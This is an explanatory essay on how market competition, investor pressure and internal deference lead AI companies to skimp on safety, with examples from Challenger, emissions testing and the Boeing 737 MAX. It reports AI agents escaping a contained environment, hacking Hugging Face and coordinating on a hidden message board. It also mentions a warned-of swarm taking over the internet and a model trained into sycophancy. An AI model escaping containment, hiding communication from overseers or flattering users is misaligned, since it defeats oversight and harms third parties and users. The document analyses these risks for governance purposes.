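# How company and market incentives can make AI riskier, and what governments can do about it

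## Who gains and who bears the harm when an AI company hurries

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Every few months, each of them has a new model nearly ready and must decide when to release it. Another month of testing may reveal a dangerous fault, such as helping users carry out cyberattacks, but it also costs money and gives a rival time to release first.

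Economists and writers on AI governance have argued that companies will tend to favor speed too heavily, and may do so even if nobody in them is greedy or careless. In an early version of this argument, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argued that competition could push AI companies to invest less in safety than the companies themselves would like. By responsible development they meant testing a system's safety and security, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. That takes staff and time, and a company may never earn the cost back through higher sales or avoided lawsuits. The cost is greatest in markets where being first is most profitable.

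### Who has a say in a release

Researchers and engineers build and test the model. A successful launch brings them recognition and, if they own shares, wealth. They also know the most about what could go wrong, and many of them would like to go slower. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. The signers wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

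Executives choose the release date and are responsible for revenue. A board of directors can overrule or dismiss them, though how easily depends on the company's charter. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, the co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and employees vote on a few limited questions. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed that duty as something that could lead some investors to discount the stock.

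Investors can lose only the money they put in, but their potential gain is unlimited. They can also take that money elsewhere, so companies compete for investors as they do for customers. When Anthropic first filed to go public, analysts thought that being first could be decisive because there might not be enough investor demand for two giant AI offerings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Customers benefit from getting a better model sooner but suffer if it fails when they use it. Rivals lose business to whichever company launches first. They may profit from a competitor's small mistake, but a large one could damage trust in all of them.

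Government is responsible for public safety, but it also relies on AI for growth and buys AI itself. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, so a costly decision to slow down would affect far more than the company that made it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump directed federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, so in this case the commercial risk came from restraint. Technology executives met Trump at the White House that September, and Basu (2026),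 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Bystanders have no say in an AI company's decisions except through government. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

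### Externalities and races

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one deciding. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives an AI example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). OpenAI makes a product, a customer buys it, and the product may hurt a third party. The price therefore leaves that risk out. Askell and colleagues mention a similar case, a recall of Volkswagens whose suspect brakes endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

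In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was running broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discusses the incident in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with what its makers want, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that damage would fall on people who had never dealt with the company responsible.

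A race to the bottom is a process in which competitors lower a standard in turn until all are at a level that none of them prefers. Suppose one company cuts its testing to move faster. Its rivals expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. Once all have done so, the companies stand in roughly the order they would have had anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues class this as a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it does better by not cooperating. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and companies can still compete on everything else.

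Externalities and races can each exist without the other. A price war is a collective action problem for the sellers, but it benefits their customers. A company with no rivals would still spend too little on preventing harm to strangers if it never had to pay for that harm. An AI race combines the two problems, and economists have begun to model the combination formally, for example in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026).

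None of this requires bad intent. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that even a person who cares unusually much about humanity's future can have an incentive to build such a system, because they personally bear only a small share of a small added risk and receive large benefits directly. If somebody else would build the system anyway, holding back also seems to save very little. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* traces the underlying psychology to Smith, who observed in 1759 that a man due to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, yet would sleep soundly after news that an earthquake had swallowed China. Like Smith's man, most people feel what happens to them more than what happens to strangers.

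### A worked example

Suppose a company can earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model a month early, but skipping that month of tests adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss, the harm multiplied by its probability, is $1 billion. Early release leaves society $800 million worse off on average.

If the company is worth $50 billion, its owners can lose at most that amount, so a 0.1% risk gives them an expected loss of only $50 million. With $200 million of extra earnings, they still expect a net gain of $150 million, so the company releases. People outside the company bear the other $950 million of expected harm.

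Let *G* be the gain from haste, *p* the added probability of disaster, *H* the harm and *V* the value of the company. A company that considers only its owners' money will hurry whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *V* (or *p* × *H*, if the harm is smaller than the company's value). Society benefits only if *G* is greater than *p* × *H*. When *G* falls between these two thresholds, hurrying is a sound decision for the owners but a bad one for society as a whole.

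Whether a company would wait depends a good deal on its size. At these odds, a company worth more than $200 billion would count more than $200 million of expected loss, and would wait. The leading AI companies are now far bigger than that. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. A company of that size, if it expected to pay in full, would count the whole $1 billion. But the gains from haste have grown as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month. Suppose a trillion-dollar company could gain $2 billion by releasing early, with the same 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The company counts $1 billion of expected loss and comes out $1 billion ahead, while society has an expected net loss of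 $8 billion. So even when companies grow, the problem remains for larger disasters. In the chapters that follow, "catastrophic harm" means harm so large that the company causing it could not pay for it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills a million people, where any award of damages would bankrupt its maker. Insurance may not cover the gap either. Nolan reports that Anthropic concedes in its filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

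The example's $200 million is a gain to society only if the company did not take it from a competitor. Customers also get a month's use of a better model, and if that were worth more than $800 million to them, early release would be the right choice for everyone. The 0.1% chance of an accident is even less certain, because nobody knows how to measure such a probability. A team that honestly estimates it at 0.01% will calculate an expected harm of $100 million and conclude that early release is good for the world. Experience will rarely correct a mistaken estimate, because even at 0.1%, 999 in 1,000 early releases earn the money without an accident.

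Suppose the company has a rival of the same size, and the $200 million comes out of that rival's sales. If both companies wait, neither gains. If one hurries alone, it ends up $150 million ahead and the other loses $200 million. If both hurry, their gains and losses in sales cancel out, and each is left with an expected loss of $50 million from its own risk. Each company is therefore $150 million better off hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both hurry and end up worse off than if both had waited, and together they add $2 billion of expected harm with no gain in sales.

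### The argument in five premises

The example treats a company as a single mind that does sums. Real companies consist of people who guess at what other people want, and a fuller argument starts from those guesses. An anticipated expectation is what a decision-maker believes a leader, customer or investor will want, whether or not they do want it. The argument runs:

1. Staff decide partly by what they expect the company's leaders to want.
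2. The company decides partly by what its leaders expect customers and investors to want.
3. These anticipated expectations favour speed over safety.
4. They reinforce one another, so that a little more haste in one place leads people elsewhere to expect and supply more of it.
5. Rivalry punishes a company that holds back alone.

If all five premises hold, companies will take risks that few of the people in them would choose. The argument has no single founding text. Its account of staff comes mainly from the sociology of organisations, and its account of investors from economics. Economists call the reinforcement in the fourth premise strategic complementarity, meaning that when one party does more of something, others want to do more of it too. The point about rivalry comes from writing on AI governance, and people inside the companies have made it for years. An OpenAI safety researcher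 who resigned in 2024 warned, in a statement quoted in a Lawfare article, that even if one laboratory wants to act responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, and that this "pushes all to speed up."

Guessing at other people's wishes can lead to caution as well as hurry. If staff believed that their chief executive valued caution, they would be cautious, and the same reinforcement would spread that caution. The direction therefore depends on the third premise, a factual claim that could be true of one company and false of another. Rivalry can make companies hurry without any guessing about leaders or investors, and the two companies in the example both hurry with full knowledge of the stakes. This difference matters for remedies because a chief executive can correct a mistaken belief about her own wishes by speaking plainly, but she can't remove the pressure from a competitor that way.

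### The case that harm is bad for business

Many people think this account is too pessimistic. On the ordinary economic view of product safety, every seller has an incentive to make safe products. Customers who learn that a product is dangerous pay less for it or go elsewhere. As OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) puts it, nobody pays much for a car without working brakes. Accidents also ruin reputations and lead to lawsuits and regulation, so a company that means to be in business for decades will take these risks into account in advance. Drug companies, for example, have strong reasons to get to market quickly, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety.

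Askell and colleagues accept much of this and add two points in its favour. The people who run and staff companies care about more than profit, and their other motives nearly always favour safety. Being first is also not always an advantage, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. But Askell and colleagues attribute the drug industry's higher minimum safety standards to a combination of regulation, liability (a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused) and market pressure, and AI companies face weaker forms of all three.

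Amodei makes a version of the optimistic case from experience in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top". He says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward. He reports that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is an interested party, and he grants in the same passage that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". There also seems to be a limit to what the upward race can achieve. On Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow its progress only if the rest of the industry does.

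Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, uses results from Petri, an automated auditing tool that puts models through realistic scenarios to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. Scores for such behaviour fell substantially at Anthropic over 2025, while competition was fierce. Google and OpenAI also made progress; xAI was the exception. Rinehart says the pressure to release new models created the incentive to build better auditing tools. These results are evidence against the claim that competition must make every model worse, but they can't show how much safer the models would have become with less competition. Rinehart also sees no guarantee that the trend will continue after the next large jump in capability.

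The optimistic case, that the market makes AI companies careful, requires that both buyers and the company can tell how safe a product is, and that the company bears the losses from an accident. These conditions roughly hold when a model gives paying customers bad answers, so the market probably does restrain its maker there. The market is less likely to prevent a rare disaster that mainly harms people who aren't the company's customers, because the first clear evidence that a model could cause such a disaster may be the disaster itself.

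## Deciding by what the company's leaders are expected to want

An employee of an AI company can cut a safety test short without being ordered to. Employees decide how many days to test, how strongly to word a report and whether an odd result is worth an executive's time. They often have only a rough idea of what the leaders would say, but they know a manager will later judge their work. Much of the research by economists and sociologists on people in this position suggests that their reports lean towards what they think the manager believes, even when the manager would rather have the truth.

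### Why reports drift towards the boss's view

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled a worker who has to find something out and a manager who has to judge how well the worker did it. The firm wants the worker to make an effort, but it can't see effort directly or check the worker's answer against the truth, which may come out too late or never. It can compare the answer with the manager's own impression, which is a reasonable test because two people who look carefully at the same thing tend to agree. If the worker had no idea what the manager thought, the best way to agree would be to work hard and report honestly. But workers usually have some idea, from remarks in meetings and from earlier decisions. If agreement earns them more, they will mix what they found with what they suppose the manager believes.

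In a simplified version of the model, suppose a tester's results put the danger of a new AI model at 8 on a ten-point scale, while remarks in a meeting suggest that the manager would put it at 2. The test results, the manager's impression and the tester's reading of the manager are all equally noisy, and nobody has any other information. The tester's bonus shrinks with the square of the gap between the report and the manager's impression. The tester's best guess at that impression gives one third of the weight to the test results and two thirds to the remarks, so the report that earns the largest bonus on average is 4, rather than the 8 the tests indicated.

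In general, let *w* be the tester's result and *h* the hint about the manager's view, and let *W*, *M* and *N* be the variances of the errors in the result, the manager's impression and the hint. The best-paid report is (1 − *k*) × *w* + *k* × *h*, where *k* = (*W* + *M*) / (*W* + *M* + *N*). The better the tester knows the manager, the smaller *N* is and the closer *k* is to 1. When *k* is 1, the report only repeats the manager's own impression.

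A manager who knows that testers shade their reports still can't undo the shading, because a report of 4 could come from a tester who found 8 and heard 2, or from one who found 2 and heard 5. In the example, an honest report would cut the variance of the manager's error by half, while the shaded report cuts it by only a sixth. The testing loses two thirds of its value, even though the tester did the work and the manager wanted to know the answer.

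The firm could pay a fixed salary instead. The tester would then have no reason to slant the report, but also no financial reason to test carefully. Prendergast concludes that a firm may sensibly give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the wish to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised.

Other economists have disputed how serious the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker. The trade-off can therefore be avoided, though much of what ambitious employees work for, such as promotion or a place on the best project, never appears in a contract. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real trouble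 lies in government, which has no such feedback. This argument works best for mistakes that cost the firm money fairly soon, because a firm whose leaders never hear about a small chance of disaster may do very well for years.

An adviser can also distort a recommendation when no bonus is at stake. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) considers an adviser who wants the same things as the decision-maker, except that the adviser ignores what the decision-maker would gain by rejecting every proposal. The adviser then tends to recommend the project that looks better to the decision-maker, even when both of them would be better off with another. A safety team might similarly propose a modest new test that executives will accept, even if the team believes that a costly change to training would do more good.

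### What managers do with bad news

The sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at several American companies in the early 1980s and described their working lives in *Moral Mazes* (1988). One former executive told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you." Bosses often avoided giving detailed instructions and left the details to subordinates, which also spared the bosses knowledge that could embarrass them later. Managers facing hard decisions looked to their superiors and peers for clues to what would be acceptable. At a chemical company, managers put off an expensive repair to a coking plant until the equipment failed, which cost many times more than the repair would have. Successful managers also changed jobs often, so they had frequently moved on by the time a mistake came to light.

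The companies Jackall studied were old, hierarchical businesses, including chemical and textile firms. A leading AI researcher can find another job within days, and so has less to fear from an annoyed boss. But managers in any large company could still leave awkward details to their subordinates. A fault in an AI model may also come to light only after the people who approved the model have moved to other work.

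Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) gives a reason not to explain every ignored danger by fear of the boss. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because the rubber seals in the rockets' joints might fail in the cold. NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers conferred in private and withdrew it. The next day the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people aboard.

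Vaughan went through the records, interviewed participants and concluded that by 1986 most of those involved sincerely thought the risk was within bounds, whereas many people had concluded that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the schedule. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, and each time engineers and managers had studied the damage, found grounds for calling it acceptable and flown again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. They had also come to take the pressure of the schedule for granted.

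If Vaughan is right, most people in the shuttle programme were not alarmed, so telling them to speak up would have changed little. The evening before the launch fits Jackall's account better. Thiokol's managers had just heard an important customer object to their engineers' advice, and they reversed that advice within the hour.

### How warnings get lost

NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, and the engineers' objection did not get past the second. The officials who gave final approval did not know that the contractor had at first advised against launching.

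Warnings can easily fail to reach a company's leaders even when no manager is especially timid. If a warning has to pass through four layers of management, and each passes it on with probability 0.8, it reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Even if each layer passed on 90% of warnings, about a third would be lost. For 90% to reach the top, each layer would have to pass on more than 97%.

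The loss of warnings also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose a chief executive thinks a new model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and that testers would certainly notice one. If warnings always got through, the executive could conclude from hearing none that the model was sound. But if a warning has to pass through four layers, each with a 0.8 chance of passing it on, hearing none lowers the chance of a serious fault only to about 6%.

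A second chain of four layers would raise the chance that a warning reaches the top from 41% to 65%, and a direct line from the tester to the top would raise it to 80%. The 65% figure assumes that the two chains fail independently. A second chain adds very little if every manager holds the warning back for the same reason, such as that a launch is two weeks away and everyone believes the chief executive is set on it.

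Colleagues can also make one another less willing to face problems. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou models people who find bad news painful and can choose to ignore it. Their denial spreads when it harms others. If my colleagues' refusal to face a problem worsens my own prospects, the truth becomes more painful to me too, and I have more reason to ignore it. Bénabou finds that in a hierarchy, realism and denial both spread downwards from the leaders.

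### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Pressure from above and ordinary business practice can together lead a company to take a risk that every one of its employees would rather avoid. Suppose one plan carries a 5% chance of a global catastrophe, and a more cautious plan carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy. Either event would make the shareholders' investment worthless, so the first plan is better on purely financial grounds, even if every employee prefers the second.

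Employees could refuse to go along with the first plan, but they would have to do it together. If all ten engineers on a project refused, the project would stop, but if only one does, the company finds a replacement and loses perhaps a few weeks. Each engineer can see this, and may reasonably decide that a careful person does more good by staying. The company might also hire people who don't worry much about catastrophe or who dislike confrontation, and divide the work so that few people see both the test results and the release plan. These practices could develop without anyone intending them, because companies tend to copy whatever has worked for their most successful competitors.

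There are good replies to this argument. Many people care about their pay, their colleagues and their families, and have no strong view about where the technology is heading, so no one needs to silence them. Those who worry most may decline to join, or leave because they feel sidelined, and dismissals may play a small part.

Other employees support the risky plan because they think it is the responsible choice. They believe that if their company went bankrupt, a less careful one would take its place. People at several rival companies seem to believe this about their own employer, and they can't all be right.

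The argument is also hard to refute. Even if a company has no policy of hiring compliant people, a critic can always say that it selects them indirectly, through "culture fit". The *Pacing the Frontier* letter is some evidence that employees are not generally silent, though signing with a thousand others is much safer than being the only one to refuse.

### Paying the people who assess risk

Some of the pressure on staff is financial. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that AI companies pay nearly all their staff largely in shares, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. A tester who holds $5 million in shares and expects a delay to lower the share price by 10% stands to lose $500,000 by recommending the delay. The paper proposes paying such people in cash.

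One objection is that changing the evaluators' pay won't help if they already warn of risks and the rest of the company ignores them. Another is that owning shares makes evaluators' warnings more credible, since someone who stands to lose a lot of money by giving a warning must mean it. The proposal's author replies that a company shouldn't judge an estimate of risk by how much money the evaluator stood to lose by making it, and that one which does has a broken system for managing risk.

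Paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares looks affordable. One commenter put a mid-level researcher's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in shares. Replacing those shares with cash would cost about $600 million a year for a thousand employees, but only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk, and for fifty people it would cost about $30 million. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The chief executive may make the final decision and arguably has the greatest conflict of interest. Researchers might also hesitate to move into evaluation if it meant giving up their shares.

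Paying evaluators in cash rather than shares removes their stake in the share price, but not their wish to please a manager. If the manager sets a yearly cash bonus based on how sound the evaluator's judgement seemed, the evaluator still has the incentive Prendergast described, to agree with the manager. A fixed salary, set by someone outside the team that wants to release the model, would address both problems. The evaluator would then need some other reason to work hard, though people who choose this work often have one.

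### Warnings at OpenAI

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the article's text as carried by Business Standard (2026), the employees said that the company added no security protocols afterwards. The break-in at Hugging Face happened months later.

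According to Yang (2026), a Chinese summary of the article for the news site DoNews, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve faster.

In this case, the executives told employees what they wanted, so the employees did not have to guess. The warning went up through every layer of the company, but the executives did not heed it. A hotline, a second reporting chain or braver staff would not have helped, but a rule against testing without adequate monitoring might have.

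OpenAI's report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), suggests that an early warning did not reach the leaders who needed it. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to agents using the board and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

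The on-call staff may have thought that their leaders would hate an interruption. Or they may have misjudged behaviour that few people had seen before, or grown used to agents doing odd things, as NASA's engineers grew used to damaged seals. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right. An investigator would have to ask the staff what they thought would happen if they stopped the run, and compare their answers with what the leaders said they wanted.

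A direct answer from an executive also shapes what staff expect next time. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes employees' earlier complaints to top leaders and the board that outsiders could too easily steal OpenAI's technology. Some of these complaints predated the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Some employees became convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

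People who have reached that conclusion may well not write the next email. This makes the premise hard to test from news reports, because reporters can find an email that an employee sent and an executive's answer to it, but not a warning that an employee never wrote because it seemed pointless. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often warnings reach a company's leaders.

### The dismissals of October 2026

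Staff face the same problem when they interpret a dismissal. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the summer's break-in. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives each researcher's version. Korbak was the technical contact for an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety group. He said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.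 She said she had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies punishing the three researchers for their views. It told NPR that all three had repeatedly broken policies on sensitive information, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, the company strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not say more precisely what they had done.

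The public record doesn't show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But the researchers' former colleagues had to draw their own conclusions. Wang wrote that the message to them was to avoid raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. If many of them believe her, they will be more careful about what they say, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. So far the evidence for such a chilling effect is mainly the word of the three people the company fired. Whistleblower laws can protect some employees who speak up, but a hesitant employee still has to guess what a manager really thinks.

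### When staff believe that leaders want caution

The wish to please can also make a company safer. In the earlier example, suppose the tester's results put the danger at only 3, but the manager seems to fear that it is 9. The report that pays the tester most is now 7, and the company may delay a model that it could have released. The report is no more accurate than before, but overstating the danger does less harm to the public than understating it. It does cause some needless delays, and a leader who later learns that the alarm was exaggerated may take the next one less seriously.

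Staff who decide by what they expect their leader to want will choose caution only if they believe the leader wants it. Praise for safety is weak evidence of this, because a leader who cares only about the release date can offer it too. A costly delay is better evidence. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that their leader values caution, that such a leader would delay a doubtful model 80% of the time, and that an indifferent one would do so 20% of the time. After seeing one delay, they should raise the 30% to 63%. If the company is under investigation and in the headlines, even an indifferent leader might delay 60% of the time, and the same delay should then raise their estimate only to 36%.

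OpenAI's staff have evidence both for and against the idea that their leaders want safety put first. In August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources, and the next month it shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions were expensive, but they came after the break-in, when outsiders were watching closely. The Next Web lists events that suggest safety is a lower priority. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power, and disbanded a successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 after 16 months. Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment team's leaders, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

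A leader who wants to be believed would do better to act before an accident than after one. They could give a named person on each shift the authority to stop a test without asking, and publicly back that person the first time they stop a test over a false alarm and delay work by a week.

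## Deciding by what customers and investors are expected to want

Company leaders who want to be cautious still have to sell a product and raise the money to build the next one. They try to predict what customers and investors will reward, much as their staff try to predict what the leaders will reward. They can base their predictions on sales figures, user ratings and often a share price. But a user rating records only whether someone liked an answer, so a company can learn almost nothing from it about whether its model could help an attacker shut down a hospital.

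### What customers can see

A customer who tries two AI models for an afternoon can tell which writes better code, costs less and is more pleasant to talk to, but not which company searched harder for a rare fault. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what this kind of ignorance can do to a market. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell for that little, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers lower their offers again. In the worst case nobody sells a good car, even though many people would pay a fair price for one.

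The argument also works when sellers choose how good to make the product. Suppose extra testing costs an AI company $10 per customer, and every customer would pay $15 for it if they could be sure of getting it. If half the companies do the testing and customers can't tell which, customers will pay only $7.50 extra for any model. The careful companies lose $2.50 on each customer, while the careless ones gain $7.50. As careful companies give up testing, the extra amount customers will pay falls towards zero, until no company does the testing even though every customer would have paid more than it costs.

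Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences can help, because they let a buyer trust a seller without inspecting the product. But they only help if the buyer cares about safety. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 extra, only 2% of its customers bought them.

### Training a model to please its users

AI companies can act on customers' wishes more directly than carmakers can, because they can train a model on customers' ratings. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training the company scores the model's answers by several measures, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answer that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes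 this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had also discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the pre-release checks measured it. The formal tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

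In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Users who pressed thumbs-up presumably did like the answer, but they were judging one answer at a time, and a flattering answer can be pleasant to read even if a month of flattery does harm. OpenAI therefore misjudged what its customers wanted, even though its data about what they liked was accurate.

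OpenAI corrected this mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests looked good. Complaints helped it correct the mistake, and they were likely because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. At that size, a fault that affects one user in 10,000 affects 50,000 people a week. But a fault that appears only when a skilled attacker looks for it may never show up in the ratings.

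### When the customer gains and other people pay

Even customers who knew every risk would have little reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers, and some would prefer a seller that let them cause it.

Car owners in New York State could choose who tested their vehicles' emissions. The state licensed private garages and dealers to do the tests and fixed the price, so stations could compete by passing cars that should have failed, but not by charging less. Drivers preferred to pass, and everyone else breathed the extra pollution. Most stations also did repairs, which gave them good reason to keep drivers happy. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year.

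In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million of these tests, carried out at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates by the number of competitors each station had within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. The pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher with each additional competitor. Since about 7% of cars failed, this meant that each additional competitor led to just over 1% of the cars that would have failed passing instead. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a competitor that close.

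Areas with many stations might differ from areas with few in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition should not matter. They found 442 stations that tested only the vehicles of their own police force, university or utility company. These had no customers to lose and were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition made almost no difference for cars built from 2001 onwards, for which the rules made cheating harder. It also made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. New stations, which had to win customers from established ones, responded to competition several times as strongly as the others. We would expect these results if stations were cheating to keep customers. But Bennett and colleagues warn that they can't prove cause and effect, since competition does not arise at random.

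The individual inspectors gained little, because almost all earned an hourly wage and bribes seem to have been fairly rare. Earlier research had found that inspectors who changed jobs adjusted to their new employer's pass rate. An inspector could therefore pass a dirty car mainly because that was the station's practice, and the station could do this because its owner expected drivers to go elsewhere if their cars failed.

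AI companies face a similar temptation when a customer asks for something that might be dangerous. A refusal annoys the customer, who can take the same request to a less strict rival, and any harm may fall on someone else. Outside evaluators who check AI models could also face this kind of pressure if they depend on the industry for work. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that some people already distrust these groups because of their close ties to AI companies and their shared funders.

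### The airlines that did not want simulator training

Airlines are more expert customers than drivers or chatbot users. They employ pilots and engineers and buy aircraft under detailed contracts. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, many airlines were flying its predecessor, the 737 NG, and wanted their pilots to switch to the new plane without expensive simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing promised to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. According to CBS News, a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on the Southwest contract alone.

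The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, traces this aim through the whole programme. The chief project engineer told the staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". Boeing left out a backup airspeed indicator partly because it might have led regulators to require the training. It also added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. According to CBS News, Boeing tried not to present MCAS as a new function, because that would have invited scrutiny and perhaps a simulator requirement. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates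 aircraft safety.

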